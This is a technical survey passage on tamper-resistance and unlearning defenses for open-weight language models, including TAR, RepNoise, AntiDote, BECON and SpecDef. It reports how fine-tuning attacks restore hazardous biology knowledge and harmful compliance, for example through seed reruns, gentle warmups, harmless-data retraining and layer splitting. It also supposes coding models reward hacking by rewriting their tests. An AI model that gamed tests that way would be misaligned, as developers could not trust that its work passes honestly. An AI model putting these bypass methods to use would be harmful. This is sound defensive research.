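The first version used 28 biosecurity attacks, most with 1,000 steps and some with 5,000. In that version, TAR averaged 31.3%, while four other unlearning methods averaged between 57.2% and 60.1%. Like TAR, one of the four maximized entropy on the forget set, but it simulated no attacks. It did worst, so high entropy before an attack evidently gives little protection.

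The first version's results also depend heavily on the balance between the two terms. When the researchers weighted tamper resistance and retention equally, the model kept 62.5% accuracy on MMLU but scored 40.8% on the biology questions after attack. With the fourfold weight on tamper resistance, MMLU accuracy was 54.9% and biology accuracy after attack was 31.3%. Without the initial Random Mapping step, biology accuracy after attack was 46.9%.

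Adapting older methods to Llama-3 was less successful. An adapted version of MLAC kept 49.1% accuracy on MMLU but scored 50.6% on the biology questions after attack. An adapted version of SOPHON, a method for image classifiers and image generators, scored 28.3% on those questions after attack, which is lower and therefore better than TAR. However, its MMLU accuracy fell to 27.2%, so it resisted relearning because it had lost most of its general ability.

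TAR was much weaker at protecting refusals. Here the simulated attacker trained the model to comply with harmful requests, and the outer loop trained it to prefer refusing even after the attack. After five real attacks, the TAR model complied with 63.9% of harmful test prompts, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. Before the attacks, the TAR model complied more often than the ordinary one, at 31.4% against 14.7%. Refusal is a behavior, so it is probably a closer analogy for reward hacking than knowledge of biology is. Based on this one comparison, TAR's results on knowledge may be a poor guide to how well it would keep a coding model from cheating.

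### The same attacks with other seeds

Qi and colleagues repeated three of the original attacks on TAR, a tamper-resistant model, with five seeds each, and its safeguard failed. The best runs scored above 60%. The safeguard can fail even when the average is 35.2%, because an attacker can rerun a failed attack and keep the best result.

Zhang (2025) also found this variation in an independent study, *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. TAR increased resistance compared with unprotected models, but the same attack could succeed under some initializations and fail under others.

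The outcome of an attack on TAR depends heavily on chance, which suggests that TAR did not remove the knowledge. Qi and colleagues found that in the failed attacks, the gradients were very large in the first few steps and the loss shot up at the same time. They then started the training more gently, with the same data and number of steps. Most of the spike disappeared, the loss fell smoothly toward zero, and the attack largely restored the model's accuracy every time.

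TAR's designers chose entropy because maximizing cross-entropy only made the loss explode early on. According to these tests, the finished model's protection also came from an early explosion in the loss.

The large gradients may also explain the long plateau. Qi and colleagues suspect that they damaged the weights so much that the model could no longer learn properly. This explanation is less certain, because AdamW rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients, which limits the damage from any single large gradient. But the same rescaling can make the steps after one enormous gradient very small, sometimes for hundreds of steps. Either effect could keep an attacker's loss high for a long time even if the model had lost no knowledge.

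When fine-tuning on the forget set restores a model's accuracy, the model might have learned the answers from the biology text in that set. To test this, Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the TAR model on the retain set alone, again with a learning-rate warmup, and this too restored most of its accuracy. They argue that training on data that contain nothing about a capability should not bring the capability back if the model has really lost it.

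This is the best evidence that TAR left the knowledge in the weights, but it depends on the contents of the retain set. The designers had earlier found misplaced biology text in TAR's retain set, and if some of it remained in the data for this test, it could account for part of the gain. A comparison model that had never learned the material would have settled this. Still, general text seems unlikely to teach a model that much specialized biology in one short run, and the gentle start is hard to explain another way. By the definitions used so far, TAR mostly produced obstruction.

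### Damage to other abilities

TAR's designers mainly used MMLU to measure how much ability the model retained. Qi and colleagues tested both public checkpoints (saved copies of the trained weights) on a wider range of tasks and found a much greater loss of ability.

| Test | Original Llama-3 | First TAR checkpoint | Corrected TAR checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
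| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 56.1% | 3.4% | 24.9% |
| HumanEval (short programming tasks) | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| Sorry-Bench (harmful requests answered) | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |

The models often produced nonsense, so their near-collapse on GSM8K reflected more than a loss of arithmetic skill. A multiple-choice test such as MMLU can miss this damage because a model only has to prefer one of four letters, whereas a GSM8K problem requires a coherent written solution.

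Both TAR checkpoints also complied with more harmful requests than the original model, as the last row shows. TAR may have made the model forget some of its earlier refusal training, a side effect that a test of hazardous knowledge would not reveal.

Qi and colleagues also asked 100 harmless biology questions, such as "What is microbiology?" The corrected checkpoint often gave garbled answers. They used GPT-2, an older language model, to compute the perplexity of each answer, a measure of how improbable its text is. Higher values mean less natural text. The original model scored 3.8, the first checkpoint 5.0 and the corrected one 16.4.

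Some of TAR's effect is nevertheless specific to the forget set. The model scores 55% on general knowledge and about 25% on hazardous biology, so it can still answer multiple-choice questions on other subjects. But because it also can't answer a basic question about microbiology, the low biology score looks more like a breakdown triggered by biology text than a loss of particular facts.

### What the designers reported and fixed

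Tamirisa and colleagues had themselves disclosed one of TAR's most important weaknesses, which was that it did not withstand either of the two attacks that used LoRA. All of the simulated attacks in TAR's training changed the full set of weights, so none used LoRA. Qi and colleagues confirmed the failure and objected mainly that Tamirisa and colleagues gave it too little emphasis in their security claims.

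The designers expected later work to close this gap easily, and they had some evidence. An earlier version of TAR had failed against an attack that trained on both the retain set and the forget set. When they added a 64-step simulation of such an attack to the inner loop, the model's accuracy after the real, 1,000-step attack fell from 63.9% to 24.7%. The average over all 28 attacks fell from 50.2% to 31.3%, so the added simulation evidently helped against many other attacks too.

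This suggests that better simulations can produce broader resistance, which counts in TAR's favor. It's less reassuring for anyone relying on the finished model, because the designers could only fix a weakness they had found. A gentle start might also be hard to add to the simulation, because the one that Qi and colleagues used lasted longer than an entire 64-step simulation.

After finding the stray biology text in the retain set, the designers retrained the model and released a corrected checkpoint. The text had worked against the unlearning because the retain loss preserved what the other term was supposed to suppress. The designers also fixed a seeding bug in their data loader.

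The corrected TAR checkpoint no longer showed the first checkpoint's jump in biology score when questions came in the model's usual chat format. But the attacks with five seeds, the gentler start and the training on retain data all used the corrected checkpoint, so the contamination can't explain why they succeeded.

TAR looks better as protection against accidental relearning. When Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned their biosecurity model on economics texts at a low learning rate, its accuracy on economics questions rose from 56.7% to 64.2%, and its score on the WMDP biology questions stayed at 24.0%. A company that adapts the model to its own field this way might never notice the safeguard, though the retain-set result shows that harmless data can restore the knowledge under other settings.

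The paper assumes that determined attackers have limited computing power and acknowledges that they can eventually get around the safeguard.

### Replacing the simulated attacker with a network

Simulated fine-tuning takes a lot of compute, and TAR needed eight large GPUs to run it on a moderately sized model. *AntiDote* (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, 2026) replaces it with a *hypernetwork*, a neural network that outputs weights for another network.

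When the defended model processes a harmful prompt, the hypernetwork takes the model's internal activations as input and produces LoRA matrices designed to make the model comply. Training alternates between two phases. First, the hypernetwork trains to produce more damaging matrices while the model stays fixed. Then the hypernetwork stays fixed while the model trains to prefer the safe answer even with the damaging matrices attached.

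This has three advantages over TAR. Producing the matrices takes a single pass through the hypernetwork, which is much cheaper than dozens of training steps. The whole attack is also differentiable, so the outer loop doesn't have to treat it as a constant. In addition, the attacks take the form of LoRA updates, which TAR's simulations had left out. (Sanyal and colleagues also stress that they compute the loss for general abilities on the model without the damaging matrices. TAR does much the same, since its retain term applies to the weights before the attack.)

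The disadvantage is that the hypernetwork makes only one change to the weights, whereas a real attacker follows the gradient for many steps and can adjust along the way. Resistance to such one-off changes might not extend to real fine-tuning, so the test against real fine-tuning matters most.

Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned ten models with between 0.6 and 27 billion weights on data that was 20% harmful. Models with ordinary safety training then gave unsafe answers to between 31.5% and 44.2% of the test prompts, compared with 24.1% to 33.0% for TAR and 5.1% to 9.8% for AntiDote. The resistance learned in training therefore carried over, at least to this kind of attack. AntiDote's advantage was smaller over the best competing method, Booster, which penalizes certain gradients. Booster ranged from 8.1% to 13.5% and did slightly better than AntiDote on one of the ten models.

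AntiDote was also tested against 52 other attacks, but that number isn't comparable to TAR's 28. Many of the 52 don't test relearning, because they manipulate the prompt or the model's activations without changing the weights.

The reported effect on general abilities is small, with average accuracy on four benchmarks slightly above the ordinary model's. However, Sanyal and colleagues measured this after fine-tuning the models on each benchmark, which could hide earlier damage. In their tests, even TAR scored 34.2% on GSM8K, about the same as the ordinary model's 35.1%, whereas Qi and colleagues had found a near-collapse when they tested TAR without such fine-tuning.

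AntiDote trains models not to give harmful answers but does not try to erase the knowledge behind them. If it worked perfectly, those answers would stay suppressed through fine-tuning. That might satisfy developers of a coding model, provided the method also works on reward hacking, which these experiments did not test. But if their model still did not cheat after being retrained on examples of cheating, they could not conclude that its knowledge of how to cheat was gone, because AntiDote could produce the same result without erasing that knowledge.

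## Representation noising and the claim to remove information

Unlike AntiDote, representation noising (RepNoise) was designed to remove what a model needs to produce harmful answers. In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) start from evidence that ordinary safety training only bypasses harmful abilities, so a little fine-tuning brings them back. They say their method works by "removing information about harmful representations".

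### Turning activations into noise

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer produces activations, long lists of numbers that the next layer takes as input, and these are the representations in the method's name. RepNoise needs two answers to each harmful question, one harmful and one safe (usually a refusal). It then trains the model to minimize

L = L_safe + a × L_noise − b × L_harmful

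L_safe is the usual text-prediction loss on the safe answers. L_noise measures how far the activations on harmful answers are from normally distributed random numbers. L_harmful is the prediction loss on the harmful answers, which training raises because the term has a minus sign. The factors a and b weight the last two terms.

RepNoise applies the last two terms at every layer. To compute a prediction loss at a middle layer, it feeds that layer's activations directly into the model's output layer. It leaves out the words of the question, which both answers share, so that the model can still process a harmful request well enough to refuse it.

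Rosati and colleagues define removal through *mutual information*, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. It is zero when the activations reveal nothing about the harmful answer. Later layers can use only what earlier layers pass on, so they can't turn pure noise into a harmful answer. The researchers also argue that with less information in the activations, fine-tuning is less likely to reach harmful weights. Their derivation drops a curvature term that they acknowledge might matter a lot.

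This definition is about activations, whereas removal in the sense used so far is about weights. For example, suppose a model computes z = w × x and then outputs v × z, with v = w = 1, so that it returns its input. If w is set to 0, the activation z is 0 for every input and carries no information about x, but v is unchanged. Suppose the model is then trained to return 1 for the input x = 1, with the loss (output − 1)²/2 and a learning rate of 1. The gradient is −1 for w and 0 for v, so one step restores w to 1, and the model again returns its input. Fine-tuning changes the weights that produce the activations, so noise in the released model's activations guarantees little about the model after the first update.

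### What the original tests found

Rosati and colleagues applied RepNoise to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a Meta model trained to refuse harmful requests, and then fine-tuned it on harmful questions and answers from the BeaverTails dataset. A classifier scored the model's answers to test questions from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples raised the undefended model's score from 0.05 to between 0.72 and 0.74, depending on the learning rate. With RepNoise, the score rose only to 0.12 or 0.13. Qi and colleagues describe the RepNoise model as still refusing over 90% of the questions. The same training without the noise term gave almost no protection against 10,000 examples.

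RepNoise had much smaller side effects than TAR. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 46% to 45%, and the defended model learned five harmless tasks as well as the undefended model did. RepNoise also resisted attacks that used categories of harm absent from the defense's training data.

A model can score low on harmfulness without refusing. When Rosati and colleagues defended other models, including several Qwen models, the lowest scores often came from models whose answers had turned into nonsense during the attack.

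To test whether RepNoise had removed information, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether a text is harmful. The probe was clearly less accurate on a RepNoise model than on the undefended one. But that model was an earlier version with a different weighting of the loss terms, and in a comparison of weightings, that setting let the harmfulness score rise to 0.65 under attack. The weighting that resisted best held the score at 0.12. With that weighting, the probe detected almost no loss of information, since its average accuracy was only 0.003 lower than on the undefended model, a difference that could easily be chance.

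Probes of this kind are weak evidence either way, because recognizing a harmful text is different from being able to write one. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reports that base models without safety training separate harmful from benign prompts almost as well as their safety-trained versions.

When Rosati and colleagues ran the RepNoise training for two passes over the data instead of one, the score after the same attack rose from 0.12 to 0.78. This is also hard to explain if the training removed information, since a second pass should then have removed more of it, or at least not undone the protection.

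### Limits the designers reported

Rosati and colleagues list several ways in which RepNoise fails:

- A higher learning rate than those in the main tests raised the score to 0.74 after 10,000 examples, and a second pass over the attack data could also break the defense.
- Retraining the defense with another random seed produced a model that failed against an attack the original had resisted.
- Fine-tuning on 100 examples from another set of harmful questions, HEx-PHI, raised the score to 0.74, while 100 examples from BeaverTails left it at 0.06.
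- A defense trained on harmful questions gave no protection against training the model to write toxic text.

The HEx-PHI result is the strongest evidence against the claim that RepNoise removes information. The questions in HEx-PHI are similar to those in BeaverTails, though they include some categories that BeaverTails lacks, such as malware. If the model had lost the ability to give harmful answers, it should not regain it from 100 examples just because they come from a different dataset. RepNoise seems to have protected the model against a particular distribution of training data.

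### The released model under repeated attack

Qi and colleagues repeated the original attacks on the released RepNoise model, using the original code. That code always presented the training examples in the same order, so every run gave the same result. They shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. The published scores fell within the range of the new runs, but at the two higher learning rates, the worst of the five runs nearly matched the undefended model.

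They also found a flaw that probably weakened the original attack. Its loss included the questions and the padding that fills out short examples, as well as the answers, so part of each update did nothing to teach harmful answers. When they used a standard training library and computed the loss on the answers alone, the attack more consistently brought the defended model to the undefended model's level.

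About 75% of the original test questions also appeared in the data used to train the defense and the attack. This overlap could have distorted the comparison, so Qi and colleagues built new attack and test sets that shared no questions with each other or with the defense data. The defended and undefended models again ended up about equally harmful.

Later results for RepNoise vary with the model. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) reports that, in models treated with RepNoise, harmful fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful answers on one benchmark from 4% to 53% for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, but only from 1% to 8% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

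### Recovery from harmless data

Qi and colleagues then fine-tuned the RepNoise model on each of two sets of 100 examples, neither of which contained harmful questions or answers. One set taught the model to act as an absolutely obedient assistant. The other consisted of ordinary instructions and answers, selected with a method for finding harmless data that weaken safety training. Fine-tuning on either set largely restored the model's harmful answers.

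The original paper contains an early sign of this. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned a RepNoise model on ten examples of the obedient persona, and its harmfulness rose from 1.03 to 3.4 on a five-point scale. The undefended model reached 4.2, so they counted the test as a success for the defense. After training on about 52,000 ordinary instructions, the RepNoise model was more harmful than the undefended one, at 2.13 compared with 1.68.

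Qi and colleagues conclude from these results, and from TAR's recovery on its retain set, that the information may never have been removed from the models. A model's capabilities after fine-tuning must come from the new data, its earlier weights, or both. If a capability returns after fine-tuning on data that contain nothing about it, the earlier weights must still have held what the capability depends on.

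One objection is that the harmless data may have taught the model to comply with requests in general. To give a harmful answer, a model needs both the relevant knowledge and a tendency to comply. All 100 examples show an assistant doing as the user asks, so training on them may have led the model to answer harmful questions using knowledge it had never lost.

This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't support the claim of removal, because it requires the knowledge to have still been there. A hundred harmless examples can't teach a model how to pick pockets (one of the topics in BeaverTails). But given the objection, we can't also conclude that the weights held a hidden willingness to answer harmful questions, since the model could have learned that willingness afresh from the harmless data.

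### A test in networks with readable weights

Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, checked the inference in small two-layer networks whose weights they could interpret. They trained the networks to detect whether an input satisfied any of several logical rules, each of which leaves a visible pattern in the weights. They then made the networks fail on one rule but still detect the others, and fine-tuned them only on examples of those other rules.

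Two of the erasure methods edited the trained network and left the rule's pattern almost unchanged. The third, distillation, trained a new network to imitate the old one on data without the rule, and the new network lacked the pattern. The table shows how often each kind of network detected at least 80% of the rule's examples again within 60 passes over the data.

| Erasure method | Pattern still in the weights | Runs that recovered the rule |
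|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent (training to raise the loss on the rule) | Yes | 46% |
| Task vector (subtracting the weight change that strengthens the rule) | Yes | 83% |
| Distillation without the rule | No | 0% |

In the edited networks, the weights moved almost exactly back along the path that the erasure had taken, so the recovery was not random drift. The distilled networks also help with the objection about compliance. They had the same kind of training on the other rules and never recovered, so the edited networks probably didn't regain the rule through a general shift toward answering "yes", which would be like a language model complying more often.

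In these experiments, recovery from unrelated data occurred only where the pattern had survived, so recovery is evidence that the pattern remains. Failure to recover is poor evidence of removal, because 54% of the gradient-ascent runs did not recover even though the pattern was there. It's uncertain how far these results from two-layer networks carry over to language models, where nobody can read the stored information directly from the weights.

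### Refusal and knowledge

The BeaverTails experiments mostly measure a model's willingness to give harmful answers. The classifier judges whether an answer is harmful, not whether it is correct or useful, and a model can write many such answers from general knowledge. Removing that knowledge would probably also remove much of what makes the model useful. The experiments therefore show that RepNoise left enough in the weights to produce harmful-looking answers, but they provide little evidence about specialized knowledge.

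Another result in the original paper suggests that RepNoise depends on the model already refusing harmful requests. Rosati and colleagues applied it to the base version of Llama-2-7B, which has no refusal training. The harmfulness score fell from 0.58 to 0.08, but fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples at the lowest of the three learning rates raised it to 0.63. The same attack left the chat version at 0.12. If RepNoise removed the knowledge behind harmful answers, it should have protected both versions. However, the method is so sensitive to its settings that the base model may have needed different ones.

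There is more direct evidence on specialized knowledge. In their 2026 paper on convergence rates, Rosati and colleagues included a RepNoise version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in their retraining tests on the WMDP biology questions. At the lowest learning rate, it was still at 46.8% after 510 steps. At a rate five times higher, it passed 60% after 40 steps, while a Llama-3.1-8B model without any defense took 30. A model that had lost the knowledge would probably have needed much longer to catch up. (Measurements of the model's curvature offer another way to look for obstruction.)

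Training on unrelated data can also bring knowledge back by restoring a more general skill. *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025) describes a model that had unlearned a set of news articles and become worse at answering questions. Training on general instructions restored both its question answering and its knowledge of the articles. As with compliance, the training may have repaired only the model's ability to retrieve the knowledge. The instructions were unlikely to include the articles' contents, so those must have come from the weights. *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) similarly found that fine-tuning-based unlearning changes how a model retrieves its knowledge and leaves the stored knowledge largely intact.

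If a model recovers knowledge after training on unrelated data, that is therefore good evidence that it still had the knowledge, provided the data really are unrelated. Recovery is much weaker evidence when the model was trained to refuse, because almost any set of helpful answers teaches some compliance and so is not fully unrelated.

The same difficulty probably arises with reward hacking, though none of these experiments tested it. A coding model needs little more than the ability to edit files to cheat by rewriting its tests. If training on harmless programming examples brought the cheating back, the model might have retained the old behavior, or it might have learned from the new data to put more weight on passing tests. Telling these apart would again require a comparison model that had never cheated.

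Cheating may nevertheless be easier to remove than knowledge learned in pretraining, because a model often learns it late in training. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on made-up birthdays and then applied three unlearning methods. For two of the methods, retraining recovered less than 35% of the information. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse, but they tested only one such dataset, and it contained facts rather than habits like cheating.

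## Slowing fine-tuning through curvature

RepNoise was designed to remove knowledge from the model, but it seems mostly to have made the model harder to retrain. Other methods are designed specifically to make retraining harder. They leave the model's knowledge in place and change the curvature of the loss so that gradient descent makes slow progress or breaks down.

### Immunizing a model against one task

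Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, want a pretrained model that is hard to train on a harmful task but easy to train on others. They start from a standard result about gradient descent on a bowl-shaped loss:

‖w_t − w*‖² ≤ (1 − σmin/σmax)^t × ‖w_0 − w*‖²

w_0 is the starting weights, w_t is the weights after t steps, and w* is the best weights. The Hessian's singular values σmax and σmin are the largest and smallest curvature of the loss, and their ratio σmax/σmin is the condition number κ, so the factor in parentheses is 1 − 1/κ. With a condition number of 10, the factor is 0.9, and the formula guarantees that the squared distance to w* shrinks a thousandfold within 66 steps. With a condition number of 1,000, it guarantees the same reduction only after about 6,900 steps.

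The analysis covers *linear probing*, in which the attacker keeps the pretrained network fixed and trains only a linear classifier on the features it produces. If the network is itself linear and the loss is the squared error, the Hessian is

H = θᵀKθ

where θ is the matrix that turns inputs into features, and K describes how the inputs in the attacker's data vary. The developer can't change K but can choose θ.

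Suppose each input consists of two unrelated numbers. In the data for the useful task, the first number varies ten times as much as the second, which gives a condition number of 10² = 100. In the data for the harmful task, both vary equally, so the condition number is 1. If the developer multiplies the second number by 10, the condition number falls to 1 for the useful task and rises to 100 for the harmful one.

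This works only because the two datasets vary in different ways. Zheng and colleagues show that the strength of immunization depends on the angles between the main directions of variation in the two datasets. If K is the same for both, the condition numbers are equal whatever the developer does. That could be a serious problem for using this method against reward hacking, because an honest solution and a cheat respond to the same programming problem, and the Hessian above depends only on the inputs, not on the outputs the attacker wants. However, this extrapolates from a linear model.

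To find a suitable θ, the researchers add two penalties to the ordinary training loss:

penalty for the harmful task = 2 / (average of σᵢ² − σmin²)

penalty for the useful task = (σmax² − average of σᵢ²) / 2

The σᵢ are the singular values of the task's Hessian. The harmful-task penalty is small when the smallest curvature is far below the rest, and the useful-task penalty is zero when all curvatures are equal. The researchers prove that, with small enough steps, training on the harmful-task penalty alone raises that task's condition number, and training on the useful-task penalty alone lowers the useful task's. The proof doesn't cover training on both penalties and the task loss together.

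In a test on house sales data, the useful task was predicting lot size, and predicting sale price stood in for the harmful task. The method multiplied the condition number by 19 for the price task and cut it to about a twentieth for the lot task. With only the harmful-task penalty, both condition numbers rose, by factors of 90 and 72. The attacker used the best possible step size at every step, so a badly chosen learning rate can't explain why the price task trained more slowly.

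The effect was smaller in deep networks, which the theory doesn't cover. When the task was recognizing car models, the condition number rose 2.4-fold in ResNet18, an image classifier, and 7.9-fold in a vision transformer. Linear probes on the car task still learned more slowly. ResNet18's accuracy on ImageNet, its original task, fell from 68.2% to 62.4%, while the transformer's rose slightly.

In the linear case, immunization removes no information as long as θ is invertible. Anyone can compute the original inputs from the features, so the lowest loss an attacker can reach on the harmful task stays the same. In the example with two numbers, the attacker only has to divide the second one by 10 to recover the inputs.

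### What plateaus add

The convergence formula gives only an upper limit on the remaining distance. The actual distance can be much smaller, as it was along x in the earlier loss with two weights. Nguyen and colleagues therefore call a high condition number necessary but not sufficient for slow training.

They derive a lower limit on the loss that remains after t steps. Slightly simplified, it is

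remaining excess loss ≥ (1 − 1/κ)^(3t) × initial excess loss − η × (weighted sum of squared gradient norms)

where κ is the condition number, η the learning rate, and excess loss the distance of the loss above its minimum. A high κ keeps the first term large, but large gradients can cancel it. The researchers conclude that a developer should also put the model on a *plateau*, a region where the harmful loss barely slopes.

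The derivation assumes a bowl-shaped loss and gradients computed on all the data at once, neither of which holds when someone fine-tunes a language model. The sum also includes the gradient at every step of the attack, but a developer mostly shapes the loss near the released weights. An attacker who moves beyond the plateau around those weights may reach regions where the loss is steep.

A small gradient is weak evidence of how close the model is to learning the harmful task. The gradient vanishes at a minimum of the loss, but it can also be small when the loss is far above the minimum. Under the same assumptions, the excess loss can be as high as the squared gradient norm divided by 2σmin. With a gradient norm of 0.01 and a smallest curvature of one millionth, that is 50.

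Nguyen and colleagues' method, BECON, adds two things to ordinary safety training. The first is a plateau term, which penalizes the drop in harmful loss after a short step along the harmful gradient. This drop is roughly the step length times the gradient norm. The second is a pair of terms meant to raise the condition number. Computing the Hessian of a large language model is infeasible, so BECON splits each batch of harmful examples into small groups and uses the squared length of each group's gradient as a stand-in for curvature. It then pushes the largest value up and the smallest down. The researchers confirmed that this raised the actual condition number, but they did so only for one LoRA module of a model with 0.6 billion weights.

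The first test of BECON used a setting where customers send their own data to a fine-tuning service. Llama-2-7B was fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, of which 80% were school mathematics problems and 20% were harmful questions with harmful answers. After this fine-tuning, a model with ordinary safety training gave harmful answers to 23.9% of malicious prompts. Adding only the condition-number terms reduced this to 20.1%, adding only the plateau term reduced it to 10.4%, and adding both reduced it to 3.7%.

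These numbers fit the theory well, but they come from the combination of model and dataset where adding the plateau term helped most, out of the twelve on which the researchers tested the condition-number terms alone. When they mixed the harmful examples with film reviews instead, the condition-number terms alone cut the rate from 36.3% to 12.5%, and the full method cut it only slightly further, to 11.2%. On Qwen3-4B with the mathematics problems, the condition-number terms did better without the plateau term. The comparison also can't cleanly separate the effect of curvature from that of steepness, because the stand-ins for curvature are gradient lengths. Still, a direct adaptation of Zheng and colleagues' method to language models gave no improvement over ordinary safety training, so BECON evidently adds something beyond that method.

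In the second test, the attacker had full control of a released Llama-2-7B and fine-tuned it only on harmful data. The table shows the percentage of answers that were harmful after different numbers of passes over that data.

| Passes over the attack data | TAR | RepNoise | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.6% | 13.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 50.6% | 16.3% | 3.4% |
| 20 | 54.5% | 15.7% | 27.5% |
| 50 | 55.1% | 43.4% | 50.2% |
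| 100 | 54.9% | 55.8% | 52.5% |

Each figure comes from a single run. In two repeats of the 20-pass attack with other seeds, RepNoise reached 44.4% and 36.9%, so its 15.7% came from a lucky seed. BECON stayed near 25%.

After 100 passes, all three defenses had failed about equally. Raising the learning rate fivefold also weakened BECON, increasing its rate of harmful answers from 1.0% to 34.3%. The lower limit predicts this, since it shrinks as the number of steps and the learning rate grow. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it. BECON also reduced general ability somewhat, with accuracy on one set of school science questions falling from 76.3% to 71.7%.

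Adding BECON to an unlearning method called NPO slowed relearning on Zephyr-7B. After three passes of relearning, the model treated with NPO alone had gone from 26% to 51% on the WMDP biology questions, while the model with BECON was still at 26%. After retraining on 60 examples, the model with NPO alone scored 63% and the model with BECON scored 36%. These tests used a single learning rate. Since the learning rate mattered so much in the attacks on Llama-2-7B, the model with BECON may not stay at 26% if more learning rates are tried.

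### SpecDef: the same outputs with higher curvature

Rosati and colleagues first presented SpecDef (spectral deformation) at a 2025 workshop, then analyzed and tested it in their 2026 paper on convergence rates. SpecDef is the clearest case of obstruction without removal because it raises curvature without changing what the model computes.

A model with one weight can show how SpecDef works. The model multiplies its input x by w = 1. SpecDef with a multiplier of 1,000 replaces w with two weights in a row, a = 1,000 and c = 0.001. The output is c × a × x, which is still x.

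Now someone fine-tunes the model to return 2 for the input x = 1. For the original model, the loss is (w − 2)²/2. The gradient is −1 and the curvature is 1, so one step with a learning rate of 1 takes w to 2, which is the solution. For the modified model, the loss is

L = (c × a − 2)² / 2

and the gradient for each weight contains the other weight as a factor:

- For c, the gradient is (1 − 2) × 1,000 = −1,000, and the curvature is a² = 1,000,000.
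- For a, the gradient is (1 − 2) × 0.001 = −0.001, and the curvature is c² = 0.000001.

The condition number at the start is therefore 10¹², the fourth power of the multiplier. (The mixed second derivative happens to be zero at this point.)

With a learning rate of 1, the first step takes c to about 1,000 and the output to about a million. The attacker has to use a learning rate below about two millionths to keep the run stable. At a learning rate of one millionth, c moves from 0.001 to 0.002, and the output is correct after one step.

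Training slows because the rest of the network has to use the same tiny learning rate as the modified layer, which isn't slow to train by itself. A weight elsewhere with a curvature of 1 would need about 6.9 million steps to cover 99.9% of its distance. The update to a would be one billionth, too small to change a 32-bit number near 1,000. Rosati and colleagues describe this as forcing optimizers into a regime where their updates are numerically ineffective.

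The problem remains with Adam, even though it rescales its steps. Its first step changes each weight by roughly the learning rate, regardless of the gradient's size. With a multiplier of one million, c starts at one millionth, so a learning rate of one millionth doubles c and therefore the layer's output. Many language models hardly learn at lower rates, so the researchers suggest starting with a multiplier of about one million.

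Each layer's weights form a matrix that stretches its input by different factors, called singular values, in different directions. SpecDef multiplies the largest of these and inserts a layer that shrinks the same directions by the same amount. Rosati and colleagues prove that the largest curvature of the loss is at least a constant times the largest singular value. That constant depends on how well the neighboring parts of the computation line up, and it can be close to zero if they line up badly. To guard against that, SpecDef can enlarge several singular values in several layers.

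The edit needs no training and no examples of the behavior, and it took less than 15 seconds on ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B. If a developer applied it to a coding model that openly rewrites its tests, the model would cheat exactly as before, but fine-tuning it on anything, including more cheating, would probably diverge.

### What happened when researchers fine-tuned SpecDef models

The main experiment used the ELM version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had unlearned hazardous biology. Rosati and colleagues enlarged the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers. They counted a fine-tuning run as divergent when the model's perplexity doubled. With a multiplier of 2,500 or more, fine-tuning diverged at all five learning rates and with all three seeds, usually within a few dozen steps. When they fine-tuned on harmful questions and answers, only a multiplier of one million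 made every run diverge. For GPT-OSS-20B under LoRA, a multiplier of 10,000 was enough.

Even with a multiplier of one billion, scores on WMDP and four tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by at most one point, presumably because of rounding. This is a much better result than TAR's, but it follows from how the method is constructed.

A small multiplier, *a*, can help the attacker. When an optimizer fixes the size of its updates, a change in *c* moves the output *a* times as far, which speeds up training as long as the updates don't overshoot. With Muon at the highest learning rate tested, a multiplier of 1,000 cut the average relearning time from 316 to 140 steps, although the runs varied widely.

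Practical optimizers that account for curvature did not get around SpecDef, although Newton's method solved the earlier two-weight problem in one step. In the model with weights a and c, exact Newton steps would also change the output in the same way whatever the multiplier. But Sophia diverged at every tested learning rate with a multiplier of 1,000, and AdaHessian did the same with a multiplier of 10,000. Muon withstood larger multipliers than the other two, but it also diverged at every tested rate once the multiplier reached 100,000. The researchers attribute these failures to errors in the curvature estimates and to changes in the curvature itself as the weights move.

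This divergence doesn't show that the model lost any knowledge of biology. Multiplying the enlarged matrix by its compensating layer gives back the original matrix, just as 1,000 × 0.001 gives 1. Apart from rounding, the result is the ELM model that relearned in 20 to 120 steps. A tester who saw only the failed runs might well have concluded that unlearning had succeeded.

How much SpecDef slows training is partly an experimental question. Rosati and colleagues present their convergence results as the number of steps an attacker needs, but the proofs they cite show that this many steps are sufficient. For plain gradient descent, the number is

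(curvature × distance to the solution)² / ε²

where ε is the gradient norm at which training counts as finished. In the model with weights a and c, the curvature is about 1,000,000 and the distance about 0.001. With ε = 1, the formula gives a million steps, and yet one step was enough. The theory makes it likely that high curvature forces small learning rates, but the claim that language models then can't be retrained in a reasonable time depends on the tested optimizers and rates.

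### The cost of undoing SpecDef

The researchers don't try to hide the compensating layers, and they note that an attacker could merge these with adjacent layers. They also prove a more general limit that applies even if a developer disguises the change.

Let M be the largest singular value of any weight matrix in the network. An attacker can replace each layer with k consecutive layers that are together equivalent to it, which reduces the largest singular value to M^(1/k). If M = 10⁶ and k = 3, it falls to 100. For a network with n layers, this adds at most (k − 1) × n layers, so the model's size grows linearly with k while the resistance shrinks to its k-th root. If a defender raises M from 10⁶ to 10⁹, the attacker needs to split each layer into five instead of three to keep the largest singular value at or below 100.

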